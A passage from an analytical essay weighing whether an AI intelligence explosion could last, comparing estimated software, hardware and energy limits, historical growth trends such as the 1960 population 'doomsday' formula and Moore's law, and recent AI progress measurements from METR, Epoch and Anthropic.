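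The AI side of the comparison is a guess about a system that nobody had built. Davidson and Houlden also assume that this system and a human expert get equally useful work out of each operation, partly because this fits the 900-fold increase in research labour at the start of their simulation. The 10²⁴ operations also leave out everything that evolution did to design the brain. That omission doesn't change how efficient a finished brain is, but AI researchers would still have to find an equally good design, and they can't learn how just from knowing that the brain exists.

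The largest gain in the table is also the least certain. It comes from the Chinchilla scaling rule, under which a language model should train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its parameters. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, which Davidson and Houlden treat as parameters, and they assume that it takes in one data point a second, or a billion in 30 years. Under the rule, it should get two million times as many data points. They report a calculation that a better balance between size and data would achieve the same performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

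Taken literally, the published Chinchilla formula implies that a learner with about 300 million connections could match a human brain after some eight billion data points. That seems implausibly good. The result also depends heavily on assuming that a person takes in one data point a second, which looks low given how much people see. With 100 a second and the same total computation, the formula gives a gain of only about a factor of ten, and with 1,000 a second the gain disappears. Davidson and Houlden admit that the brain may follow a completely different rule, and their range for this gain starts at a factor of ten.

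Davidson and Houlden measure the room for improvement upwards, as extra capability from the same amount of training. If software improved by 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of their range, training with 10²⁸ operations would produce a system as capable as the original methods could have produced with 10³⁹. Measuring downwards would mean matching the original 10²⁸-operation system with only 10¹⁷ operations, which by their figures the brain performs in 100 seconds. They accept that there may be much less room downwards, because reductions in training eventually reach very hard limits.

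This is a problem for models that count AI researchers, because a labour explosion needs the same chips to run more and more of them. The relevant distance is therefore the smaller, downward one, which Davidson and Houlden don't estimate. Their simulation avoids the problem by treating a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. But it then depends on capability continuing to rise across many orders of magnitude of effective compute, far beyond any training run so far.

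The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden could find in Epoch's data was a hundredfold in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Even the low end of their range, a millionfold, is far larger, so past gains offer little support for the range. Progress before full automation also uses up some of the room for improvement. In a version of the simulation that starts earlier, they place the limits three orders of magnitude further away because they assume developers will cover that distance before AI does all the research.

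Still, the low end of the estimate is 6 orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold rise in efficiency needs only 3. The low end would have to be too high by a factor of a thousand for software limits to rule out such a rise. It could be that far off, given how the numbers were produced, but Thorstad's suggestion that familiar algorithms may already be close to the best possible is no better supported, and the efficiency of human learning is evidence against it.

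### Training data

Ord treats data as a separate limit. The data that AI developers have, or could acquire during an explosion, contain little of the knowledge in some fields, especially knowledge that people can't put into words or that depends on context. So an AI system could be very intelligent but lack certain skills because it had no way to learn them.

Ord doesn't say how far away this limit is, but the table of gains over the brain allows a rough check. Its first three rows all depend on more or better data. Without them, the remaining gains multiply to between 2 and 5.5 orders of magnitude. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 4 and 11.5 orders of magnitude, so even this pessimistic case leaves room for a thousandfold rise in efficiency. But the rise would be limited to what can be learned from the available data, which might be mathematics and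 programming much more than skills like running a hospital.

| Limit | Remaining distance in orders of magnitude | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 6.5 | Firm physics, rough conversion into operations |
| Silicon chips | 2.3 | One estimate, for chips of the present kind only |
| Software | 6–16 | Mostly informed guesses |
| Training data | none given | – |
| Energy on Earth | 5.5 | Fairly firm as a physical maximum |
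| Energy from the Sun | a further 9 | Firm as a physical maximum |

Davidson and colleagues add up the remaining room for improvement in software, chip technology and energy on Earth, and arrive at about 24 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At the recent pace of a factor of ten a year, that room would run out in about 24 years, or sooner if growth accelerated. They don't account for regulation or falling returns to research, which could slow progress long before any of these limits did.

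### What more intelligence can't achieve

All these distances measure how much more computing might become available, or how much more efficient it might become. What the extra computing achieves depends on the problem. Suppose a computer can handle problems up to size 100, and its power then rises a thousandfold.

| How the cost grows with size *n* | Largest manageable problem afterwards |
|---|---|
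| In proportion to *n* | 100,000 |
| As *n*² | about 3,200 |
| As *n*³ | 1,000 |
| As 2ⁿ | 110 |

The last row applies, for example, to a search through every setting of *n* on–off switches. Each extra switch doubles the work, so a thousandfold rise in computing power lets the search handle only ten more. If AI captured all the Sun's energy and used all 33 orders of magnitude in Davidson and colleagues' total, it could handle 110 more switches.

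Prediction faces a similar limit in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If an error in the initial data doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a useful forecast by just 20 days. More computing power wouldn't supply those measurements, because somebody has to install better instruments.

Ord lists intractable prediction among the limits on intelligence itself, and adds that predicting other agents may be as hard as predicting chaotic systems. An optimal reasoner would also have to run experiments to learn new facts, and it could lose a game sufficiently unbalanced against it. For example, a perfect chess player who starts with only a king and a few pawns will lose to any competent opponent with a full set of pieces.

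Many tasks avoid these limits. For some problems, the computing required grows slowly with size, as in the first three rows of the table. For others, a very good answer is enough. A delivery company can use a route a few percent longer than the best one, and finding such a route can take far less computing. A better method can also avoid the exponential growth by exploiting structure in the problem, and for many problems that look exponentially hard, nobody has proved that no fast method exists. A thousand times as much computing can always solve a thousand times as many separate problems of the same size as before, which is useful if the work consists of many small jobs. An agent that can act repeatedly often doesn't need a long forecast. A driver stays on the road by continually correcting the steering, without predicting the whole journey.

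AI research probably belongs largely among these tasks. A system with 100 yes-or-no design choices has about 10³⁰ possible versions, but researchers don't try them all. They test a promising change, keep it if it works, and go on from there. Recent efficiency gains came about this way. So exponentially hard problems needn't stop the self-improvement loop, but they do weaken the inference from a thousandfold rise in efficiency to the almost godlike powers that Thorstad asks defenders to justify. A system might be vastly better than people at writing software and finding flaws in it, but only slightly better at forecasting a war.

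### Stalling far below the limits

Ord argues that an intelligence explosion might end far below the limits of intelligence. Discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes assume that it would end only at those limits, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. But the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power. The explosion could also stop before reaching those levels because of limitations in the AI system that started it.

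Suppose AI systems between capability levels 30 and 50 can't find a way to improve themselves, but systems above 50 can, up to a million. A process that starts at 1 stalls at 30. If people had built a system at level 51 by some other method, it would have reached a million. Both processes face the same physical limits but end up more than four orders of magnitude apart.

Ord mentions that this might happen because a system strains under its own growing size or complexity. Another possibility is that the first system has poor judgement in some area that later progress depends on, and passes this weakness on because it can't recognise a better successor. Human researchers, new chips or new data might then restart the process. But researchers would need time to find out what was missing, and if the stall came after a thirtyfold gain, the quick thousandfold rise would not have happened, even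 if physical limits would have allowed it.

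## How long fast growth has lasted in other cases, and who bears the burden of proof

Nobody has yet seen an AI system improve itself through several orders of magnitude. But population, economic output and computer hardware have long records, and people have tried to forecast all three by extending a curve.

### The population forecast of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. As Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a simple growth law to them. The result was

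$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent almost exactly equal to 2. Population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that von Foerster and colleagues were partly joking, but they proposed a serious mechanism. In most species, crowding slows growth because more animals compete for the same food. They argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster. Their curve typically missed the data by only about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

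| Year | Formula (billions) | People alive (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Population ran ahead of the forecast for decades. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It fell behind soon afterwards. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people.

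The slowdown was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the total population. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year, when the formula gave 1.7%. By 1994 population needed to grow by 3% a year to stay on the curve, but growth had been slowing for a quarter of a century. The total was still above the curve only because of fast growth in earlier years. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts growth in 2026 at 0.83%.

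Population growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children, while most of them were getting richer. The demographer Frank Swiaczny, quoted in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, says that the average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now. *End of the world in 2026?* instead blames the formula's failure on its neglect of finite resources, but food technology largely kept up with population, as von Foerster and colleagues expected. The link from greater production to more people broke, and no one could see that coming from two thousand years of population totals.

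Refitting the curve to end later only postpones the problem. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a hyperbola ending around 2100 also fits the population record reasonably well. But on that curve, population would now be growing by more than 1% a year, and the growth rate would be rising.

The UN (2024) expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. This is still its latest projection, because budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027, according to [Re]Group Weekly's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. Some demographers expect an earlier and lower peak.

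The UN's population forecasts have been much more accurate than the hyperbola's. In 1984 it forecast when population would reach eight billion, and was within a few months of the actual date, November 2022. The 1960 formula gives 2003. UN demographers project births and deaths instead of fitting a curve to the totals, so falling birth rates affect their forecasts directly.

Von Foerster and colleagues were confident partly because they were extending two thousand years of evidence by only 4%. That figure is correct for time, but a hyperbola can grow far more in a few years than in its whole earlier history. Their data included only about five doublings of population, and they were extrapolating to infinitely many.

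### Twelve thousand years of acceleration

A defender of the singularity hypothesis can reply that population growth accelerated for a very long time before 1968. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the record back a million years. As Roodman describes it, he combined population estimates with the theory that technological progress depends on the economy itself. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at the same time. Better technology supports more people, who have still more ideas.

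Roodman studies gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. That is a 46,000-fold rise, or more than 15 doublings. The early doublings probably took millennia, but the latest took 19 years.

Roodman adds random shocks to a growth law that allows larger economies to grow faster, so the same law can produce an early or a late industrial revolution. He fits the model to the historical data and simulates 10,000 histories. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones. When he starts the simulations in 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047 in the median case, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

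In Roodman's model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is one in 10⁶⁹. It is this small because the model includes random shocks and uncertainty about its parameters, but not uncertainty about whether the growth law is right or will continue to hold. Roodman himself doesn't expect output to become infinite.

Standard economic models can also produce explosive growth if people reinvest output in every input, including technology, so his work is more than curve fitting. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of technology, labour and capital, and each generation increases every input by the economy's output at the start of that generation. Doubling labour and capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. Each input then grows from 1 to 2, 6 and 42, while output grows from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology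 and population grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

The early data are poor. Roodman's first two points are 5,000 years apart, and scholars estimate ancient populations from scattered evidence. Before 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of early output mostly follow estimates of population. Roodman's series therefore isn't independent confirmation of Kremer's for that period. But even a tenfold error in the starting figure would leave the average doubling time at more than 600 years, compared with 19 years for the latest doubling. Growth certainly accelerated over the whole period, but the shape of the acceleration is uncertain.

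The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of growth modes. Output grows at a roughly steady rate within each mode, and the rate jumps when a new mode begins, as it did with the spread of farming and later with industry. A few such jumps can produce data that a hyperbola also fits well.

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its forecast with the next data point. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while all four points since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the points would be spread evenly across the percentiles. The high values suggest that industrialisation was a break with the past, as in Hanson's account.

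The low values matter more for forecasts. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Magnus Vinding sees them as a strong sign that the model doesn't describe the economy's actual path. Without the random shocks, Roodman's curve grows by a factor of about 2.5 between 2000 and 2019, whereas world output only doubled. By 2019 the curve requires growth of more than 6% a year.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers an explanation for why growth accelerated for so long and then stopped accelerating. Over the past 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology. Once people in richer countries started having fewer children, higher output no longer produced more inventors, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years.

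The best argument for taking the long record seriously is that if AI systems can do the work of inventors, income can buy more of them, which restores the broken link between income and the number of inventors. The argument still assumes that AI can replace people in enough of the research that human work is no longer a bottleneck, and ancient history provides no evidence on whether it can.

Even if the old acceleration resumed, it might not be quick. On Roodman's smooth curve, economic output takes about 20 years from 2019 to rise tenfold and another seven to reach a thousand times its 2019 level. Davidson counts growth of more than 30% a year as explosive, and at exactly 30% a thousandfold rise takes 26 years. Both figures are for economic output, not intelligence. The 46,000-fold rise in the past came from more people with better tools and knowledge, and no individual became thousands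 of times more intelligent.

Hanson's account can be more dramatic than the hyperbola. Projecting from earlier jumps, he expects the economy to enter a new growth mode within about 70 years and then double every 7 to 16 days. At that rate, output would rise a thousandfold in two to five months. So someone who thinks history consists of separate jumps can't simply assume that growth will stay slow. But Hanson's projection rests on very few jumps, and Vinding points out that most economists expect growth to decline.

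### Trends that held steady

Moore's law is the best example of fast growth that lasted. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, or about 25 doublings in 50 years. Someone who had seen only the first five doublings and extended the trend would have correctly predicted the next 20.

The growth in transistor counts is a precedent for the persistence claim, and it shows that fast growth doesn't always stop after an order of magnitude or two. But it isn't a precedent for accelerating growth, because transistor counts doubled about every two years throughout. Chip companies also needed more and more research to keep up that pace.

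Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes the chipmaker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence made up of people and machines. Intel used its latest processors to design better ones, yet its percentage growth slowed as it got larger. Naam makes the same point about Google.

Intel's history shows that a feedback loop can exist without causing explosive growth, but it is weak evidence about AI systems that can do all the research themselves. Intel needed large teams of people for each design, and faster processors helped with only part of their work. Its sales also depended on how many chips customers wanted.

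Energy use in the United States grew for even longer. Vinding cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that it rose by an average of 2.9% a year for about 350 years, or roughly 22,000-fold. Much of this growth must have come from settlers spreading across a continent, which they could do only once. Growth has been below that average since about 1980.

A steady trend can suddenly stop predicting well, as happened with supercomputers. The performance of the world's 500th-fastest machine grew exponentially from the early 1990s until 2010 and then slowed. The combined performance of all 500 also grew exponentially, until about 2013. According to Vinding, this combined performance was later lower than what the fastest machine alone would have reached if the earlier trend had continued.

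Predictions of a slowdown can fail too. Vinding discounts the rapid growth from 2012 to 2018 in the computing power used for the largest AI training runs, partly because it didn't seem to have continued after 2018 and partly because DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Both were reasonable grounds for doubt, but companies went on to spend far more on training, and the largest runs kept growing.

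### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

The logistic equation shows why it is so hard to see the end of a trend in advance. Its growth rate is

$$k\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* has reached 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it was at the beginning. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% slower, so growth of 40% a year has dropped to 36%. The level of *A* is also 10% below the exponential curve that it originally followed. Ordinary measurement errors can easily hide differences of this size.

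Suppose two quantities start on the same exponential. One has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and the other has a ceiling ten times higher. Their current levels differ by only about 9%. Someone whose measurements are accurate to 10% can't reliably tell them apart, although the first can still grow tenfold and the second about a hundredfold.

At the midpoint, the curve is half as high as the original exponential and its relative growth rate has halved. The difference is easy to see by then, but *A* can only double once more, so it is too late to correct most of the forecast. If *A* initially doubles every two years, it takes about 13 years to go from 1% of its ceiling to the midpoint.

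Better data on growth rates help, as they did with population, but a falling rate doesn't always mean that a permanent ceiling is near. One technology can level off while another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes in computers. An S-curve fitted only to vacuum tubes would have missed the later progress. It is also a mistake to assume that a replacement will always arrive in time.

### Whether the hypothesis is extraordinary

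Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. By an extraordinary claim he means one with a low prior probability, so it is unlikely before we consider the particular evidence for it. Showing that an explosion is possible, or giving a few suggestive reasons to expect one, is therefore not enough to make it likely.

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

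$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{probability of the evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{probability of the evidence if it is false}}$$

The table gives the probability of a claim after evidence that is 10 or 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Prior probability | After evidence with a ratio of 10 | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
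|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

By the same rule, accelerating growth today is weak evidence for the persistence claim, because we would be about equally likely to see it whether AI progress was going to stall after a few doublings or continue through ten.

Thorstad is clearly right that the prior probability of the singularity hypothesis matters, but he doesn't give a number for it. He calls the hypothesis extraordinary because it assumes unusual growth that continues until machines are as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice.

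Defenders can reply that growth in the world economy has accelerated over thousands of years, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. On this view, someone who expects the economy to keep growing by a few percent a year is also extrapolating, but from a much shorter period. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of explosive economic growth, so a large rise in AI capability would be unsurprising if such growth occurred.

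The reply makes it less surprising that growth might accelerate again at some point. It gives much less support to the claim that intelligence will rise a thousandfold within a few years. Anyone who appeals to 12,000 years of history also has to explain why growth did not accelerate in the last few decades, as the pattern predicts it should have.

How unusual the hypothesis looks depends on the cases we compare it with.

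| Quantity | Time for a thousandfold rise | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| World population | about 12,000 years, up to 1975 | rose until 1968, then fell |
| World output | about 1,300 years, up to 2019, on Roodman's curve | rose over the long run, but below the model's forecasts since 1990 |
| US energy use | about 240 years at the average rate | roughly steady, then slower since about 1980 |
| Transistors in the best circuits | 20 years | steady |

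All four quantities have risen a thousandfold, so a rise of that size isn't extraordinary by itself. With transistors, it took 20 years at a steady rate. None of the four rose that much within two or three years, and the two whose growth accelerated over the long run took more than a millennium. Bostrom's 18-month explosion therefore needs much stronger evidence than Chalmers's version, which allows decades.

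These cases are also unrepresentative. People study Moore's law because it lasted so long, and few write about the many technologies that improved threefold and then stopped. Electric motors already turn about 90% of their energy into useful work, so their efficiency can't double. Roodman mentions aviation, which reached the Boeing 747 and the Moon within a few decades and then slowed. Including more technologies like these would make lasting growth look rarer.

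On the other hand, most ordinary technologies don't do the research that improves them, so AI research might resemble the old population loop more than electric motors in this respect. There is no neutral way to decide which similarities count, so a reasonable prior for a thousandfold rise within a few decades could be 1% or 10%. Evidence ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise a 1% prior to 9% and a 10% prior to 53%.

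Thorstad gives five reasons for scepticism: the extraordinary nature of the claim, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits and the weak link between computing power and intelligence. The last four are part of why growth usually slows, so a low prior based on how often growth has slowed in the past already partly reflects them. Counting them again at full strength would make the hypothesis look less likely than it is. They should lower its probability further only if there is reason to think they affect AI more than they affected the comparison cases.

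Critics of the singularity hypothesis also bear some of the burden of proof. Thorstad's argument supports giving the hypothesis a low probability until better evidence arrives. But he also writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", a stronger claim that needs its own support. The history of growth is much better evidence against an explosion lasting months than against a thousandfold rise over 20 years.

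## What AI progress data show, and what would test whether growth will last

AI progress now has a short record. It can show that AI systems have become more capable, that they are improving faster than before, or that fast improvement has lasted through a large rise in capability. Only the third is persistence, and only up to the level AI has reached.

### METR's time horizons

In its January update, METR (2026) put GPT-4's 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but METR's measurements are unreliable above that length. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the time horizon rose about 270-fold in three years, which is 2.4 orders of magnitude, or eight doublings.

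Sceptics should take this seriously, because a time horizon a thousand times as long as GPT-4's is only two doublings away. But that horizon would be 58 hours, or about a week and a half of human work. An AI system that reached it would be very useful, but nobody would call it a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

The doubling time depends on which models and which tasks METR includes.

| Models released | Doubling time, current tasks | Doubling time, earlier tasks |
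|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 195.8 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 165.3 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 108.9 days |

Growth has clearly sped up, but these figures don't show that it is still speeding up. All three periods include the models released since 2024, so a single jump around that time would produce the same pattern. METR estimates 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, so the period since 2023 also begins with almost no growth. Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for that period by a fifth.

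Part of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with a time horizon of 60 minutes. But growth stayed fast. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days.

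Errors in the human completion times matter less for the trend. METR times each task by averaging the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for uncertainty in the averages, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons were much less certain, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more able people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

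The faster growth since 2024 could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of developers' computing power. While that share is small, developers can increase it much faster than they can buy chips, but they can do this only once.

METR can no longer test this prediction with its old tasks, because the latest AI systems fail so few of them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.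 But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Other evidence on judgement is more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Both results could be right, because choosing between next steps is a narrower task than designing an evaluation from scratch.

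### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has been roughly steady since then rather than continuing to accelerate.

A model's score can rise steadily while effective compute grows exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by *e*, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to a model's score. A tenfold increase therefore adds 15 points, and a thousandfold increase adds 45. A rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year, the same pace as in Epoch's earlier estimate.

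This relationship has stayed close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude of training compute, with each tenfold increase adding about as many points as the one before. That is some of the best evidence for persistence. But because the relationship only connects compute with test scores, it doesn't show that researchers, human or artificial, will keep making compute more effective at the same rate.

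Most of the growth in scores probably came from larger training runs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. By these figures, larger runs add almost ten points a year and better algorithms add about seven. Staff at the leading companies also grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. With so much growth in these inputs, scores would have risen quickly even if AI had contributed nothing to research.

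### Faster progress inside AI companies

Measurements at a single company give more direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. If that figure is right, AI raised the pace of progress by about 70%.

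That is strong evidence that the feedback loop exists and has become important, but weaker evidence about the size of its effect. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other AI developers. METR allows for anything from a 1.3-fold to a threefold increase in pace.

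The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose as before. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9, which suggests that growth was still accelerating, but the difference is small compared with the width of the interval.

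METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data, and found no evidence of a serious one in the next 12 months. This finding is the closest to a direct judgement about whether growth will last, but METR has little confidence in it. If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by ten each year, a year at double speed multiplies it by a hundred, so even if METR is right, its forecast covers two orders of magnitude, not three.

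By Anthropic's figures, the share of work led by AI rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This shows how quickly automation can spread, but it is a poor guide to whether growth will last, because a share can't exceed 100%. The figures also depend on Anthropic's own models, which rated the work. Anthropic staff told METR that research still advances mainly through people working with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions.

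Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses less dramatic data from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, about how they use AI in their own work. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Naam concludes that benchmarks consist of unusually tidy tasks and that the gap between them and real work is widening.

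Naam is probably right about the tidy tasks, since METR has found that AI does worse on messier ones. The slow growth is harder to interpret, partly because five months is a short period. Researchers also tend to give AI harder work as it improves, so its success rate can stay flat while its abilities grow.

### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

A twofold speed-up doesn't mean that the loop can keep going by itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or training compute. They reduce the question to a chain of three effects. Better AI makes research more productive, more research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI better. Multiplying the strengths of these effects gives the strength of the loop,

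$$s = r \times u \times 6.5$$

Here *r* is the returns to research and *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index. The 6.5 is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of *e*. If *s* is above 1, progress can accelerate without outside help.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself only if *u* is above 0.15, the 15% threshold. To estimate *u*, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear productivity gain from AI, but Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% a point, or 0.087 in logarithms. This is the estimate of *u*, and it makes *s* about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback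 loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration".

A loop this strong can still make progress much faster. Each gain leads to another that is 56% as large, then one that is 56% of that, and so on. The total is

$$1 + 0.56 + 0.56^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.56} \approx 2.3$$

If staff and chips keep growing steadily and *s* stays at 0.56, algorithmic progress eventually settles at more than twice the rate it would have without feedback. If staff and chips then stop growing, progress gradually slows. METR's twofold speed-up could therefore come from a feedback loop that can't sustain itself or from one that is becoming strong enough to do so.

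Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain in productivity is very likely an overestimate, which would make the estimate of *s* too high. But they also list a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, which the loop would already have passed.

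Newer staff reports also suggest a stronger effect. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. At the 15% threshold, a doubling of productivity corresponds to 4.5 index points. If the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, these reports would imply a self-sustaining loop. But METR considers the reports very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

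Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They accept that the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. From a tentative extrapolation of METR's time horizons, they estimate that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that last several months. They define an intelligence explosion as years of advances happening in months or less, so a loop barely above the threshold would accelerate too slowly to qualify.

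Their main quantitative evidence is an average of past estimates of *r*. If *r* stayed at that level after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Reaching that pace takes 8.5 doublings of software quality, a 360-fold rise, so the calculation already assumes most of the claim that growth will last.

Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches its limits. They also say that past estimates may be too high, because they come from years of rapid growth in computing power, or too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run. The paper makes a reasonable case for preparing for an explosion but offers no independent evidence that returns would hold up.

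### Which evidence would help most

Better evidence about persistence is possible. The table ranks six kinds by how directly they bear on whether growth will last.

| Evidence | Result that would support persistence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurements of *r* | It stays above 1, or falls only slowly, over many doublings | It drops well below 1 within a few doublings |
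| Progress with chips and staff held fixed | Later doublings of efficiency take no longer than earlier ones | Each doubling takes much longer than the last |
| Experiments that vary labour and computing power | A hundredfold increase in AI labour greatly speeds up research | The benefit levels off after a small increase |
| Records of generation times | Cycles get shorter without bringing smaller gains | Cycles stop shortening while the gains shrink |
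| The share of research that needs people | It keeps shrinking, past 10% and then 1% | It gets stuck well above zero |
| Estimates of the remaining room | Independent methods agree on several orders of magnitude | Existing methods approach a floor |

The first priority is to measure *r* repeatedly, because a trend would show whether the process is weakening. Past estimates mostly give a single average. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls steadily from 1.2 to zero at a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. On that assumption, after five doublings *r* would have fallen by 0.30 with the nearest ceiling and by 0.11 with the farthest. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure *r* to within about 0.1, far more precisely than anyone has so far.

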